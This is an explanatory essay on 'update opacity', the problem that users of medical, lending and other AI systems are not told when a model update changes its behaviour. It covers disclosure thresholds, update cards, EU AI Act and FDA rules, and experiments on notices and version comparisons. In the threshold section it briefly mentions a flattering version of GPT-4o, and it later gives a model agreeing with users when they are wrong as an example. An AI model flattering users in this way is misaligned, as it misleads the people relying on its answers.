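Hatherley argues that none of the existing methods for making opaque models easier to use removes update opacity. Post-hoc explanations cover only the current version of the model. A bi-factual explanation would compare the old and new diagnoses directly, but Hatherley expects it to be only an approximation.

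Model cards are short documents that report how well a model performs under different conditions and for different groups of people. Some compare versions, so they could alert a doctor to an update that made a model worse for older patients. Hatherley objects that developers often neglect to revise the cards when they update the model. He also thinks the comparisons are usually too broad to help with a particular decision.

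Hatherley argues that a better model does not guarantee better decisions, because users may still be working from what they learned about the old one. So even if performance tests show that the new version is more reliable, users may need an explanation of the update rather than being expected to defer to it.

Average accuracy is also little guide to which version is right when the two disagree. Suppose an update raises accuracy from 90% to 92% by correcting 5% of all cases and getting another 3% newly wrong. If the versions never give two different wrong answers, they disagree in 8% of cases, and the new version is right in five eighths of those, or about 63%. A doctor who remembers that the old version gave a different diagnosis should therefore be much less than 92% confident in the new one.

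However, a developer can calculate the 63% from the same test cases, and could also calculate separate figures for children or older patients. Hatherley's criticism therefore applies to tests that report only averages. More detailed tests could show users where to be careful, though they would not explain the model's reasoning.

### Do people expect more of machines than of experts?

Human experts also change their advice without explaining why. A patient may ask a specialist the same question two years apart and get contradictory answers. Medical bodies regularly revise treatment guidelines, and doctors may follow the new version without knowing why it changed. Objecting to unexplained changes only when a machine makes them could therefore be a double standard.

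Hatherley's first reply is that unexplained change causes trouble wherever it occurs. Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, recommendations on protective equipment changed often and without clear reasons, which left many healthcare workers confused and distrustful. He then gives several reasons to worry more about machines:

- An expert can answer questions about why their advice has changed.
- A small update can alter a model's outputs dramatically, while experts' judgements tend to be more stable.
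- People are prone to automation bias, which means that they accept a machine's output instead of looking for other evidence.
- One model can influence millions of decisions, far more than one expert.

The point about being able to ask experts why their advice has changed is weaker than it looks. Experts can give sincere but mistaken accounts of their own reasoning, and a junior doctor may not dare to ask. A chatbot will also answer such a question, though even a fluent answer may not give the real cause. Hatherley offers no measurements showing that experts are more stable than models, and some experts change their minds abruptly.

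Scale is a better reason. If one specialist adopts a bad idea, colleagues who haven't adopted it may notice. If a developer sends a faulty update to every hospital, they may all start making the same mistake on the same day. But the developer can also warn every user with one message, which nobody could do for thousands of specialists who change their minds separately.

Guidelines are a harder case for Hatherley, since a document cannot answer questions and may affect as many patients as a model does. But doctors can read a guideline, so they can compare the old and new editions, find the sentence that changed and apply it to their next patient, even if they do not know the reason for it. They cannot do this with an opaque model. The comparison with guidelines is therefore, if anything, a reason to give users a dated description of what changed, and it does not excuse silent updates.

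### Too little information or too much

Users who aren't told about updates are left with outdated beliefs about the system, as happened to the workers in the assembly-line game after an incompatible update. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject disclosing every change, because users would have to search through many trivial notices for the few that matter. Stopping updates would avoid both problems, but the model would gradually become less suited to its patients or customers.

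Sending too many notices can cause a problem similar to false alarms. If a developer sends a notice for each of 50 updates a year and only three affect a particular doctor's work, she will probably learn to dismiss the notices unread, including the three she needs. She is then no better informed than if the developer had sent nothing, although the developer can claim to have warned her.

The evidence is stronger for the harm from outdated beliefs, which showed up in an experiment, than for the worry about notices, which is mostly inferred from how people respond to too much information in general. Ferrario and Hatherley say that researchers still need to test how different disclosures affect users. The balance also depends on the task. A wrong film recommendation is a minor problem that the user soon notices, so leaving a change unannounced does little harm. An early warning is more valuable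 to a doctor, who may not find out about a wrong prediction for weeks.

Hatherley suggests that developers could issue an update card with each new version of a model. The card would include the new performance figures and describe important changes in the model's training data, limitations, biases and error boundary. Developers could also use it to report whether the model's "point of view" has changed, for example if it now diagnoses a condition more readily. They could instead revise the existing model card and highlight the new passages.

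Hatherley sees several limits to this idea. A developer who updates a model every other day would have to produce about 180 cards a year, which is hardly feasible. Users might also find the cards another burden. He doubts that a card reduces update opacity directly, because it describes the new version's general characteristics rather than how its reasoning differs from the old version's. By the looser standard he later adopted with Ferrario, a card could do so if it described the change well enough for users to act on it.

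*Guidelines for Human-AI Interaction* (Amershi, Weld and colleagues, 2019) had already offered designers similar advice. It condensed 168 recommendations from companies, the press and academic papers into 18 guidelines. Guideline 14 is to update and adapt cautiously by limiting disruptive changes, and Guideline 18 is to notify users when the system adds or updates its capabilities. The two work together because a developer who avoids disruptive changes has fewer to announce.

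Amershi and colleagues asked 49 design practitioners to look for examples of the guidelines in 20 popular products, to test whether the guidelines were relevant and clear. One participant found that a music service adapted cautiously by changing only the songs listed below the current selection. Another found that a navigation app used small captions for important new features and pop-up messages for those that needed the user's attention. The study shows that practitioners could recognise the guidelines in real products, but it did not test whether following them improved anyone's decisions.

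Cautious updating was also hard to judge in a single session, as one participant remarked. Nobody reported a good or bad example of it in the two activity trackers. A reviewer who spends an hour with a product can see its pop-ups but is unlikely to see how an update changes its behaviour.

A company can also easily follow the notice guideline without telling users what they need to know. If a retrained program makes new errors on older patients but has no new features, a company that thinks of capabilities as features might not announce the update.

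### How a threshold could decide what to disclose

Ferrario and Hatherley propose measuring each update and telling users about it only if the system has changed by more than a set amount. Their three-step method takes the idea of assessed limits from the EU AI Act and its measurements from the monitoring engineers already do on deployed models.

**1. Separate permitted changes from those that need a new assessment.** Before release, the provider (the company that supplies the system) specifies which changes are acceptable. An update that exceeds these limits must trigger a reassessment, a return to the old version or some other intervention. The remaining steps cover updates within the limits.

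**2. Measure the system and assign it a level.** The provider draws up a trustworthiness profile, which lists the properties the system needs in order to work correctly and a way to measure each one. The properties might include accuracy, resistance to changes in the data, security and the effectiveness of human oversight. At time *t*, the measurements form a list **m**(*t*). A function *L* then converts the list into one of a few trustworthiness levels:

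*T*(*t*) = *L*(**m**(*t*)).

A simple example has three levels, with accuracy as the only property and boundaries at 0.68 and 0.9. If accuracy falls from 0.95 to 0.91, the system stays at the top level, but if it falls to 0.89, the system drops a level and someone has to respond. Ferrario and Hatherley prefer levels to a continuous score because small fluctuations should not cause repeated reviews. But a system whose accuracy hovers around 0.9 could still move back and forth between levels.

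**3. Measure how far the system has moved within its level.** If *t*₀ is the date of release and *tᵢ* is the date of a later update, the provider discloses the update when

Δ(**m**(*t*₀), **m**(*tᵢ*)) > *ε*.

Here Δ is the distance between the two lists of measurements, and *ε* is the disclosure threshold. A simple way to calculate the distance is to add up the absolute differences between the lists. The provider can weight some measurements more than others, or count a decline more heavily than an improvement.

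This also helps when a system is updated continuously. If each update moves the system by 0.02 in the same direction and the threshold is 0.05, the third update brings the total distance to 0.06 and triggers a notice. A provider who compared each version only with the one before it would never send a notice, however far the system moved in total.

But comparing each update with the original release creates a different problem. Suppose the provider announces the third update, doctors adjust to it, and the provider then goes back to the original model. The rule requires no notice because the model is the same as the original, even though the doctors' new habits are now wrong for it. Comparing each update with the version users were last told about would be better. This would still catch a series of small changes, and it would avoid repeating a notice when little has changed since the last one.

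Accuracy can also stay the same while individual outputs change. The provider could therefore add the number of negative flips to the profile, preferably for each patient group, so that the distance reflects new errors as well as averages.

The provider also chooses what to measure and where to set the threshold, and may prefer a high one to avoid worrying customers. Ferrario and Hatherley would make the provider record its reasons and take responsibility for updates it did not disclose. Investigators could examine that record after an accident, but it helps users beforehand only if somebody checks the threshold. A threshold also cannot detect a change that nobody thought to measure. For example, it would have flagged the flattering version of GPT-4o only if the profile had included a measure of flattery or something closely related.

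### A stroke program after eight months

Ferrario and Hatherley illustrate the method with an invented program for hospital emergency departments. The program uses brain scans, the patient's age, the time since symptoms began and other clinical data to recommend one of three actions: treat the patient on site, transfer them to a specialist stroke centre, or monitor and reassess. Doctors have to act within minutes or hours, so they cannot investigate each recommendation and depend on what they have learned about the program.

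The program has been in use for eight months and is still at its highest trustworthiness level. New software on the hospitals' scanners then changes the images slightly. The provider retrains the model on recent cases and adjusts its decision threshold. The model's overall performance improves a little, but it now recommends transfer more often for some elderly patients with moderate stroke scores. Its recommendations for borderline cases also switch between treatment and transfer more often, and the pattern of overnight alerts changes.

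The example comes with no measurements or disclosure threshold, but made-up figures can show how the calculation might work:

| Measurement | At release | After the update | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.01 |
| Accuracy for patients over 75 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.00 |
| Share of patients over 75 recommended for transfer | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.08 |

The total distance is 0.09, so a threshold of 0.05 would trigger a notice. If the provider had measured only accuracy, the distance would have been 0.01 and the doctors would not have been told about the change. The choice of measurements can therefore matter as much as the threshold.

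Once the update passes the threshold for disclosure, the provider still has to work out what each group needs to know. Doctors see a short banner in the program with the date of the update and a warning that transfer recommendations for patients over 75 may differ from before. They can tap it to see which recommendations changed, for which patients and in which direction. Hospital managers get a longer summary to help them oversee the system, and auditors get the full test results and technical records.

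Ferrario and Hatherley imagine that four days after the update, a junior doctor who doesn't know about it keeps a patient for monitoring instead of sending them to the stroke centre, as should have happened. The patient deteriorates. The provider can show that the program stayed within its permitted limits, and the hospital can show that it trained its staff when the program was introduced. Neither can show that the doctor knew about the change. With the proposed system, the provider would have a record of the notice, and the hospital would have a record that staff had acknowledged it.

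Such a record would help to establish who knew what, but it might not have helped the patient. Doctors could learn from the banner that recommendations may differ, but not whether the new ones are better. The update made the program recommend transfer more often for some elderly patients, whereas this patient needed a transfer and did not get one. A doctor who had read the notice might have looked at the case more carefully, or might have assumed that a program that now recommends more transfers would have recommended one for this patient if it was needed.

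A doctor can tap "OK" on a notice without reading it, or read it and still follow wrong advice. Ferrario and Hatherley therefore go too far when they say that decisions made after an acknowledged notice are made under conditions of appropriate reliance. If the hospital treats the tap as proof of understanding, the notice may do more to shift blame to the doctor than to improve the decision.

### What the law requires

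The EU AI Act places its most detailed duties on high-risk systems, which include some used in recruitment, credit scoring and medical devices. The European Commission's *Article 13* page gives the rules on information as consolidated in July 2026. Providers must supply instructions for use to deployers, which are the hospitals, banks and others that use the system in their work. Several of the required contents bear on updates:

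- the accuracy that deployers can expect, and any known circumstances that could affect it
- where appropriate, how well the system performs for particular groups of people
- any changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined in advance, at the initial conformity assessment
- the arrangements for human oversight, including technical measures that help deployers interpret the outputs
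- necessary maintenance, including software updates

A conformity assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before it goes on the market. A hospital that reads the instructions should know in advance which changes the provider has planned. But Article 13 does not itself require the provider to send a message when a planned change takes effect. The instructions have to be correct, so the provider would presumably have to revise them if an update made the stated accuracy wrong. Even then, a doctor could be using the new version before anyone at the hospital had read the revised instructions.

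Larger changes can require a new assessment. According to Ferrario and Hatherley's summary of the Act, a modification is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it and it affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems. Extending a diagnostic program to a new group of patients could count, and so could an unplanned update that materially changes its accuracy. Changes to how people supervise or override the system can also affect compliance. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider planned, documented and had assessed at the start do not count as substantial.

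These duties apply later than EU lawmakers first intended. The National Law Review reports that a 2026 amendment moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the law firm Paul Weiss gives the new date as 2 August 2028. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) says the difficulties that led to the amendment arose partly from delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

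The same amendment weakens a duty that could have helped staff understand notices. The Act originally required providers and deployers to ensure that their staff knew enough about AI, but now they have to take measures to support the development of that knowledge. The European Parliament and Council also allow the Commission to limit some of the Act's requirements for products whose own safety laws give equivalent protection. Medical device law, as well as the AI Act, may therefore affect what a hospital learns about a medical program.

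In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical software and can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. Ferrario and Hatherley, drawing on a 2021 account, say the plan covers what kinds of change the manufacturer expects to make and how it will make them while keeping the device safe and effective. The manufacturer also monitors how the device performs in use.

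Such a plan lets a manufacturer improve a device without seeking a new approval for each planned change. But users won't necessarily know about a change just because it was approved in advance. A hospital should also find out when the manufacturer will announce a change, and whether the announcement will reach the doctors or only the department that bought the software.

### Lawful changes that could still mislead users

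Article 13 does not require anyone to announce every change to a high-risk system when it happens, even if the change affects how users should rely on the system. Ferrario and Hatherley mention retraining, recalibration, and changes to data processing, supporting software and the interface. The examples below assume that the provider planned and documented the change as the Act allows, or that the change does not affect compliance. Other laws or a hospital's contract might still require a notice.

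| Change | How it could mislead an experienced user |
|---|---|
| The provider lowers the cutoff for an alert | Each alert is less likely to be right than users expect |
| The provider retrains the model on recent patients | Errors move from one group of patients to another while average accuracy stays the same |
| The provider changes how the program handles missing test results | A patient with an incomplete record now gets a low risk score instead of a high one |
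| The provider rounds the confidence levels on the screen | Borderline cases look the same as clearer ones |

Users may need to be told about even a useful change, such as the lower cutoff. Suppose a program used to flag 100 of every 1,000 patients, 60 of them correctly. With the lower cutoff it flags 160, 72 of them correctly. It now finds 12 more patients who need treatment, but the share of correct alerts falls from 60% to 45%. A nurse who still assumes that an alert is probably right will rely on it too much. If she notices only that false alarms have risen from 40 to 88, she may start ignoring alerts and miss the extra patients the change was meant to find.

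Article 13 applies only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. A company could therefore retrain a general writing assistant without giving its customers the information that Article 13 requires, even if some of them have learned to trust it with contracts or medical letters. Unless another law or a contract requires disclosure, whether these users find out about a change depends largely on the company's policy.

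## Which ways of showing a change help users judge it?

A notice can alert people to an update they would otherwise miss, as many participants did in a study by Mohanty and colleagues. But users still have to work out whether the new version is better for their purposes, and in which cases.

### Telling people about an update

In *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024) tested whether a short message can restore trust after an AI has made a run of mistakes. In one experiment, 150 people judged whether a simulated AI had named shapes correctly, and in another, a different 150 did the same with animals. Half the pictures showed familiar things, such as a triangle or a cat, so people could easily tell when the AI was wrong. The rest showed invented shapes with names like "Pyrangle", or obscure animals such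 as the markhor. People judged these correctly about half the time, no better than guessing.

Everyone went through three rounds of ten pictures. The AI was right 80% of the time in the first round, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. Before the third round, each of five groups of 30 people saw something different:

- an apology from the AI
- a denial that it was to blame
- a promise to do better
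- an announcement that its model had technical improvements, followed by a six-second wait to make this convincing
- no message

During the bad round, average trust on a scale from 1 to 7 fell from 3.9 to 3.2 for shapes and from 4.4 to 3.7 for animals. After the third round, people who had read about an update trusted the AI more than they had in the first round. Their trust was about 0.7 points higher than that of people who had seen no message, and about one point higher than that of people who had seen the denial. The apology led to more trust than the denial, but not significantly more than no message. Trust after the promise was about the same as after no message.

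Part of the extra trust was reasonable. If the AI really has a new model, the old model's mistakes are weaker evidence of what it will do next. People who saw no message had no such reason to give those mistakes less weight. But this justifies trusting the AI at most as much as in the first round, when it was also right 80% of the time. Some participants assumed that an updated model would be more accurate.

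Like the other three messages, the announcement also acknowledged that people had lost trust and ended with a hope that they would trust the AI again. A neutral line giving the date of the update might have had less effect. Pareek and colleagues compared the messages by how much people said they trusted the AI, so the effect on how often people followed the AI is less clear.

Accuracy recovered in every group, so the experiment cannot show what happens when a company announces an update that fixes nothing. Suppose half of all updates repair a fault like this one, raising accuracy from 20% to 80%, and the other half leave it at 20%. After reading the notice, a user should expect the AI to be right 50% of the time. If it then names a familiar picture correctly, the chance that the update worked rises to 80%, and a second correct answer raises it to 94%. If the first answer is wrong, the chance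 falls to 20%. The notice is therefore a good reason to check a few answers before trusting the AI again.

Checking an AI's answers can mislead people, because they can check only what they know. Participants were more likely to accept the AI's answer about an unfamiliar picture if it had just named a familiar one correctly (the odds were about 1.6 times as high). Pareek and colleagues warn that this habit misleads people when the AI is much better at one kind of picture than the other. An update can create such a gap, for example by making a diagnostic program better at identifying common diseases, which a doctor can easily check, and worse at identifying rare ones.

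### Letting people compare the old and new versions

In *Assessing Policy Updates*, Matan Solomon, Ofra Amir and Omer Ben-Porat tested whether people could judge an update by watching the old and new versions at work. Their 280 participants helped improve an agent, a program that chooses its own moves, in a simple grid game. The agent gained 4 points for collecting a blue ball and 2 for a green one, and lost 2 for a red ball, 3 for stepping into lava and 0.1 for every move.

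There were five rounds. In each, the participant watched the agent play on one board and corrected its moves. The system then proposed a new policy, which is the set of rules that decides the agent's move in each situation. It did not train this policy on the spot but picked it from a small set of ready-made ones, according to how well it matched the participant's corrections so far. The corrections covered only a few situations, so a policy that matched them could still be worse overall. The researchers told participants who saw a comparison that an update could help or harm, and then let them accept or reject it:

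| Group | People | What they saw after each update | Could they reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice only | 69 | A message announcing the update | No |
| Same board | 62 | Both policies on the board they had just corrected | Yes |
| Random board | 76 | Both policies on a board picked at random from 18 | Yes |
| Most different board | 73 | Both policies on the board where their scores differed most | Yes |

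A choice counted as correct if the chosen policy had the higher average score across all 18 boards. When the update had made the agent worse, people who saw the most different board chose correctly 72.7% of the time, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board. The same-board group accepted most of the harmful updates. The system had picked the new policy to fit their corrections, including those on that board, so the policy could look good there and still do badly on other boards.

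The same board was more useful for judging the agent's play on that board. When an update was an improvement, people who saw the same board judged the update's effect on that board correctly 89.8% of the time, compared with 77.7% for people who saw the most different board. Over all updates, people made better general choices after seeing the most different board than after seeing a random one, so the benefit came partly from how the researchers selected the board, not only from seeing a new one.

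The results for the notice-only group are harder to interpret. The researchers compare the percentage of this group's updates that raised the agent's average score (65%) with the other groups' correct choices. But that figure measures how often updates helped, not how well people judged them, since nobody in this group could reject an update. The researchers also treated multiple choices by the same person as independent, which makes the differences look more certain than they are.

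At the end, participants chose whether they or the agent would play one more round for a bonus that depended on the score. People who had seen the most different boards handed over to the agent most often. The difference was significant compared with the random-board group (*p* = 0.02), but not compared with the same-board group (*p* = 0.068) or the notice-only group (*p* = 0.078). In the most-different group, but not in the others, people who handed over had better agents than people who did not, which suggests that people in that group had some sense of how good their own agent was.

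Handing over to the agent is the right decision only if the agent would score more than the participant. The researchers compared the agents' scores with each other but not with the participants' scores, so it is unclear how many of these decisions were right. On average, participants thought the agent was worse at the game than they were. They chose whether to hand over only once, after all five rounds, so the experiment does not show how each update changed their willingness to rely on the agent.

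People's opinions of the demonstrations were a poor guide to which worked best. The three groups that saw a demonstration did not differ significantly in overall satisfaction. The same-board group agreed more strongly that the demonstration helped them see how their feedback had changed the agent, even though they were much worse at rejecting harmful updates than people who saw the most different board.

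### Finding the moments where two versions disagree

A developer can play two policies on 18 boards and compare the scores, but cannot do this for every situation that a self-driving car might meet. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, describe a way to find useful comparisons by running two agents in a simulator:

1. Let the first agent play, and at every step look up what the second would do in the same situation.
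2. When they disagree, let the second agent go its own way for a few steps and record where it ends up. Then return to the point of disagreement and carry on with the first.
3. Repeat with the roles reversed, because the agent in charge determines which situations come up.
4. Rank the disagreements by how much better one end point is than the other, adding together both agents' estimates.
5. Show people the highest-ranked disagreements as short clips, leaving out near-duplicates.

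The ranking matters because many disagreements have no consequences. Two agents may overtake a vehicle on different sides and be in the same position a few seconds later. *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same definition of disagreement and also records where each agent ends up after a set number of steps.

Amitai and Amir tested the clips on 74 people who were asked to pick the better of two agents at Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river. One group saw clips of disagreements. The other saw each agent's most important moments, which a program selected separately for each agent. The people who saw disagreements did significantly better on all three pairs of agents.

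One of these pairs resembles an update, because the two agents differed only in how long they had trained. The agent trained for 2,000 games averaged 110,000 points, and the one trained for 1,000 averaged 50,000. People who saw the separate clips still struggled to pick the better agent. Their comments suggest that they were put off by a single clip in which the stronger agent hopped between logs as if it could not decide where to go.

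### Rules for where two versions differ

Clips suit agents that move around, but they are less useful for a program that approves loans. In *Dynamic Interpretability for Model Comparison via Decision Rules*, Rida, Lesot and colleagues (2023) consider programs that give one of two answers, and propose using words and numbers to describe the cases where an update changes the answer. Their method runs both versions on the training data and labels each case by whether the answers match. It then trains a decision tree to predict these labels, and each branch that ends in "different" becomes a rule. The method does not need to look inside either version.

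For example, a bank might run its old and new lending models on 1,000 past applications and find that they disagree on 50. The tree might produce the rule that the models disagree on applicants who earn between £30,000 and £40,000 and owe more than £10,000. Suppose 60 applications fit the rule, and the models disagree on 45 of them. The rule's precision, the share of the cases it covers where the models disagree, is 45/60, or 75%. Its recall, the share of all disagreements that it covers, is 45/50, or 90%. A loan officer could then take extra care with the applications that fit the rule, about 6% of the total, and work as before on the rest.

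The rule does not show which version is right. If the old model approved all 45 of these applicants and the new one rejects them, the bank can check how many repaid their loans. If 27 did, the old model was right more often for this group, and the officer should be wary of the new rejections. The bank cannot check this when the new model approves people the old one rejected, because it never lent to them.

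Rida and colleagues tested the method by retraining models on data they had altered in three ways. The table gives average results for data on electricity prices when each rule had to cover at least 1% of the cases.

| Change to the data | Number of rules | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small random errors | 2.0 | 52% | 25% |
| Values swapped between cases | 30.3 | 57% | 51% |
| A large, sudden shift | 7.5 | 86% | 82% |

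A handful of rules captured most of the differences after a sudden shift, but the rules missed three quarters of the differences after small random errors. They were still right 95% of the time about whether the two versions would agree, but that figure is misleading because the versions agreed on nearly every case. For swapped values, allowing rules that covered only a single case produced about 550 rules, far too many for anyone to read, and they still missed about half the differences.

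This is a serious limit, because routine retraining can produce the small, scattered changes that the rules miss. If a bank showed its officers two short rules, they might think that nothing else had changed. Rida and colleagues measured readability by the number and length of the rules and left tests with users for later work.

### Explaining why an answer changed

A difference rule describes where the versions disagree, but not why. *Contrastive Explanation* (Miller, 2018) distinguishes two kinds of question. "Why did the program diagnose pneumonia rather than bronchitis?" compares the diagnosis with one the program did not make. "Why did it diagnose pneumonia in May but bronchitis in June?" compares two diagnoses it did make. Hatherley calls the answer to the second question a bi-factual explanation.

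Miller draws on the philosopher Peter Lipton, who argued that an answer to a contrastive question should cite a cause of one event that has no counterpart in the history of the other. The answer can leave out whatever the two cases share. Suppose a program gives 3 points for fever, 2 for low oxygen and 2 for crackling sounds in the lungs, and diagnoses pneumonia at 5 points or more. An update lowers fever to 1 point. A patient with fever and crackling sounds now scores 3 instead of 5, so the program no longer diagnoses pneumonia. Full explanations of the two results would each list both findings, whereas a bi-factual explanation needs to include only the lower score for fever.

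Miller argues that contrastive explanations are easier to give and to understand because they are shorter. Hatherley worries that bi-factual explanations would add to the mental load of people who already have a decision to make. Both can be right, because a bi-factual explanation would give a doctor less to read than two full explanations but more than no explanation. The added burden depends largely on how often the doctor has to read one.

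*ReasonX* (2026) shows how a program could produce something close to a bi-factual explanation for decision trees. It applies an old tree and a retrained tree to the same case and compares the rules behind each decision. In one demonstration, the rules differed slightly in their upper limit on capital gains. *ReasonX* also compares the changes to the case that would have reversed each decision. Some of those derived from the old tree no longer fully held for the new one. A bank could use this comparison to find out which earlier advice to applicants is out of date.

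### Comparing language models

Language models are harder to compare in this way because their inputs are not a short list of features, such as income and debts, and nobody can try every possible prompt. *Model-diff* (2024) therefore samples inputs and calculates how far apart two models' output values are. A developer could use these numbers to look for large differences, but a user would need a description more like "the new version agrees with you more often when you are wrong".

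*Alteron* (2026) produces a readable report for simpler language programs that sort texts into categories. It changes the text in ways that should not affect the answer, such as altering capital letters, and checks whether the program's new version answers as consistently as the old one. In a small trial, three machine learning engineers, another software engineer and four academic researchers read its reports on a prepared comparison. Seven of the eight correctly named the capital-letter test as the one that blocked the new version's release.

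The trial had no comparison group, and its participants were specialists doing a developer's job. Finding a failed test in a report is also easier than predicting what a new version will do with the next text. A stronger study would give only some ordinary users a description of the changes, then ask all of them which of a set of new prompts the old and new versions would answer differently.

### How a comparison can mislead

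Explanations that only approximate each version of a system can badly misrepresent how the versions differ, as Hatherley feared. Suppose two versions disagree in 5% of cases, and a developer writes simple rules for each version that match its answers 95% of the time. If the two sets of rules make unrelated errors, they will disagree in about 13.5% of cases, and only a third of those will be real differences between the versions. Training rules on the disagreements themselves, as Rida and colleagues do, avoids this problem. The developer can also run both versions on fresh cases and publish the rules' precision and recall, so that users know how much the rules miss.

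A real example can also mislead people if it is not typical. A new policy might score one point less than the old one on 17 of the 18 boards and ten points more on the last. It would be worse on average but better on the board where the scores differ most. People who saw only that board would probably accept the update. Boards like this may explain why people accepted some of the harmful updates in the grid experiment.

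Amitai and Amir found the same problem in a second study, in which 45 people watched agents drive on a busy highway and judged what each one prioritized most. In one comparison, clips of disagreements worked clearly better than separate clips, mostly because the separate clips happened to show one agent only in the bottom lane. In another, the disagreement clips happened to show an agent driving fast with no traffic in its lane, so it seemed to give less priority to keeping its distance than it really did. A count alongside the example would help, such as "the new version does worse on 17 of 18 boards".

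Choosing the most informative example also requires knowing what users want. The researchers could find the most different board because they had set the value of every ball. One passenger in a self-driving car may value speed and another a smooth ride, so a clip that is decisive for one could mean little to the other.

Comparisons also take time, and the participants in these experiments were paid for theirs. A doctor is unlikely to study five clips or a page of rules after every update, and even pilots tended to look at their mode display only when they expected a change. A hospital could instead run both versions for the first few weeks and show the old answer only when it differs from the new one. If the answers differ in 5% of cases, a doctor with 40 patients a day would see two comparisons a day. The doctor might still take a difference as a sign of improvement, as some of Wang and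 Yin's participants seem to have done with changed explanations.
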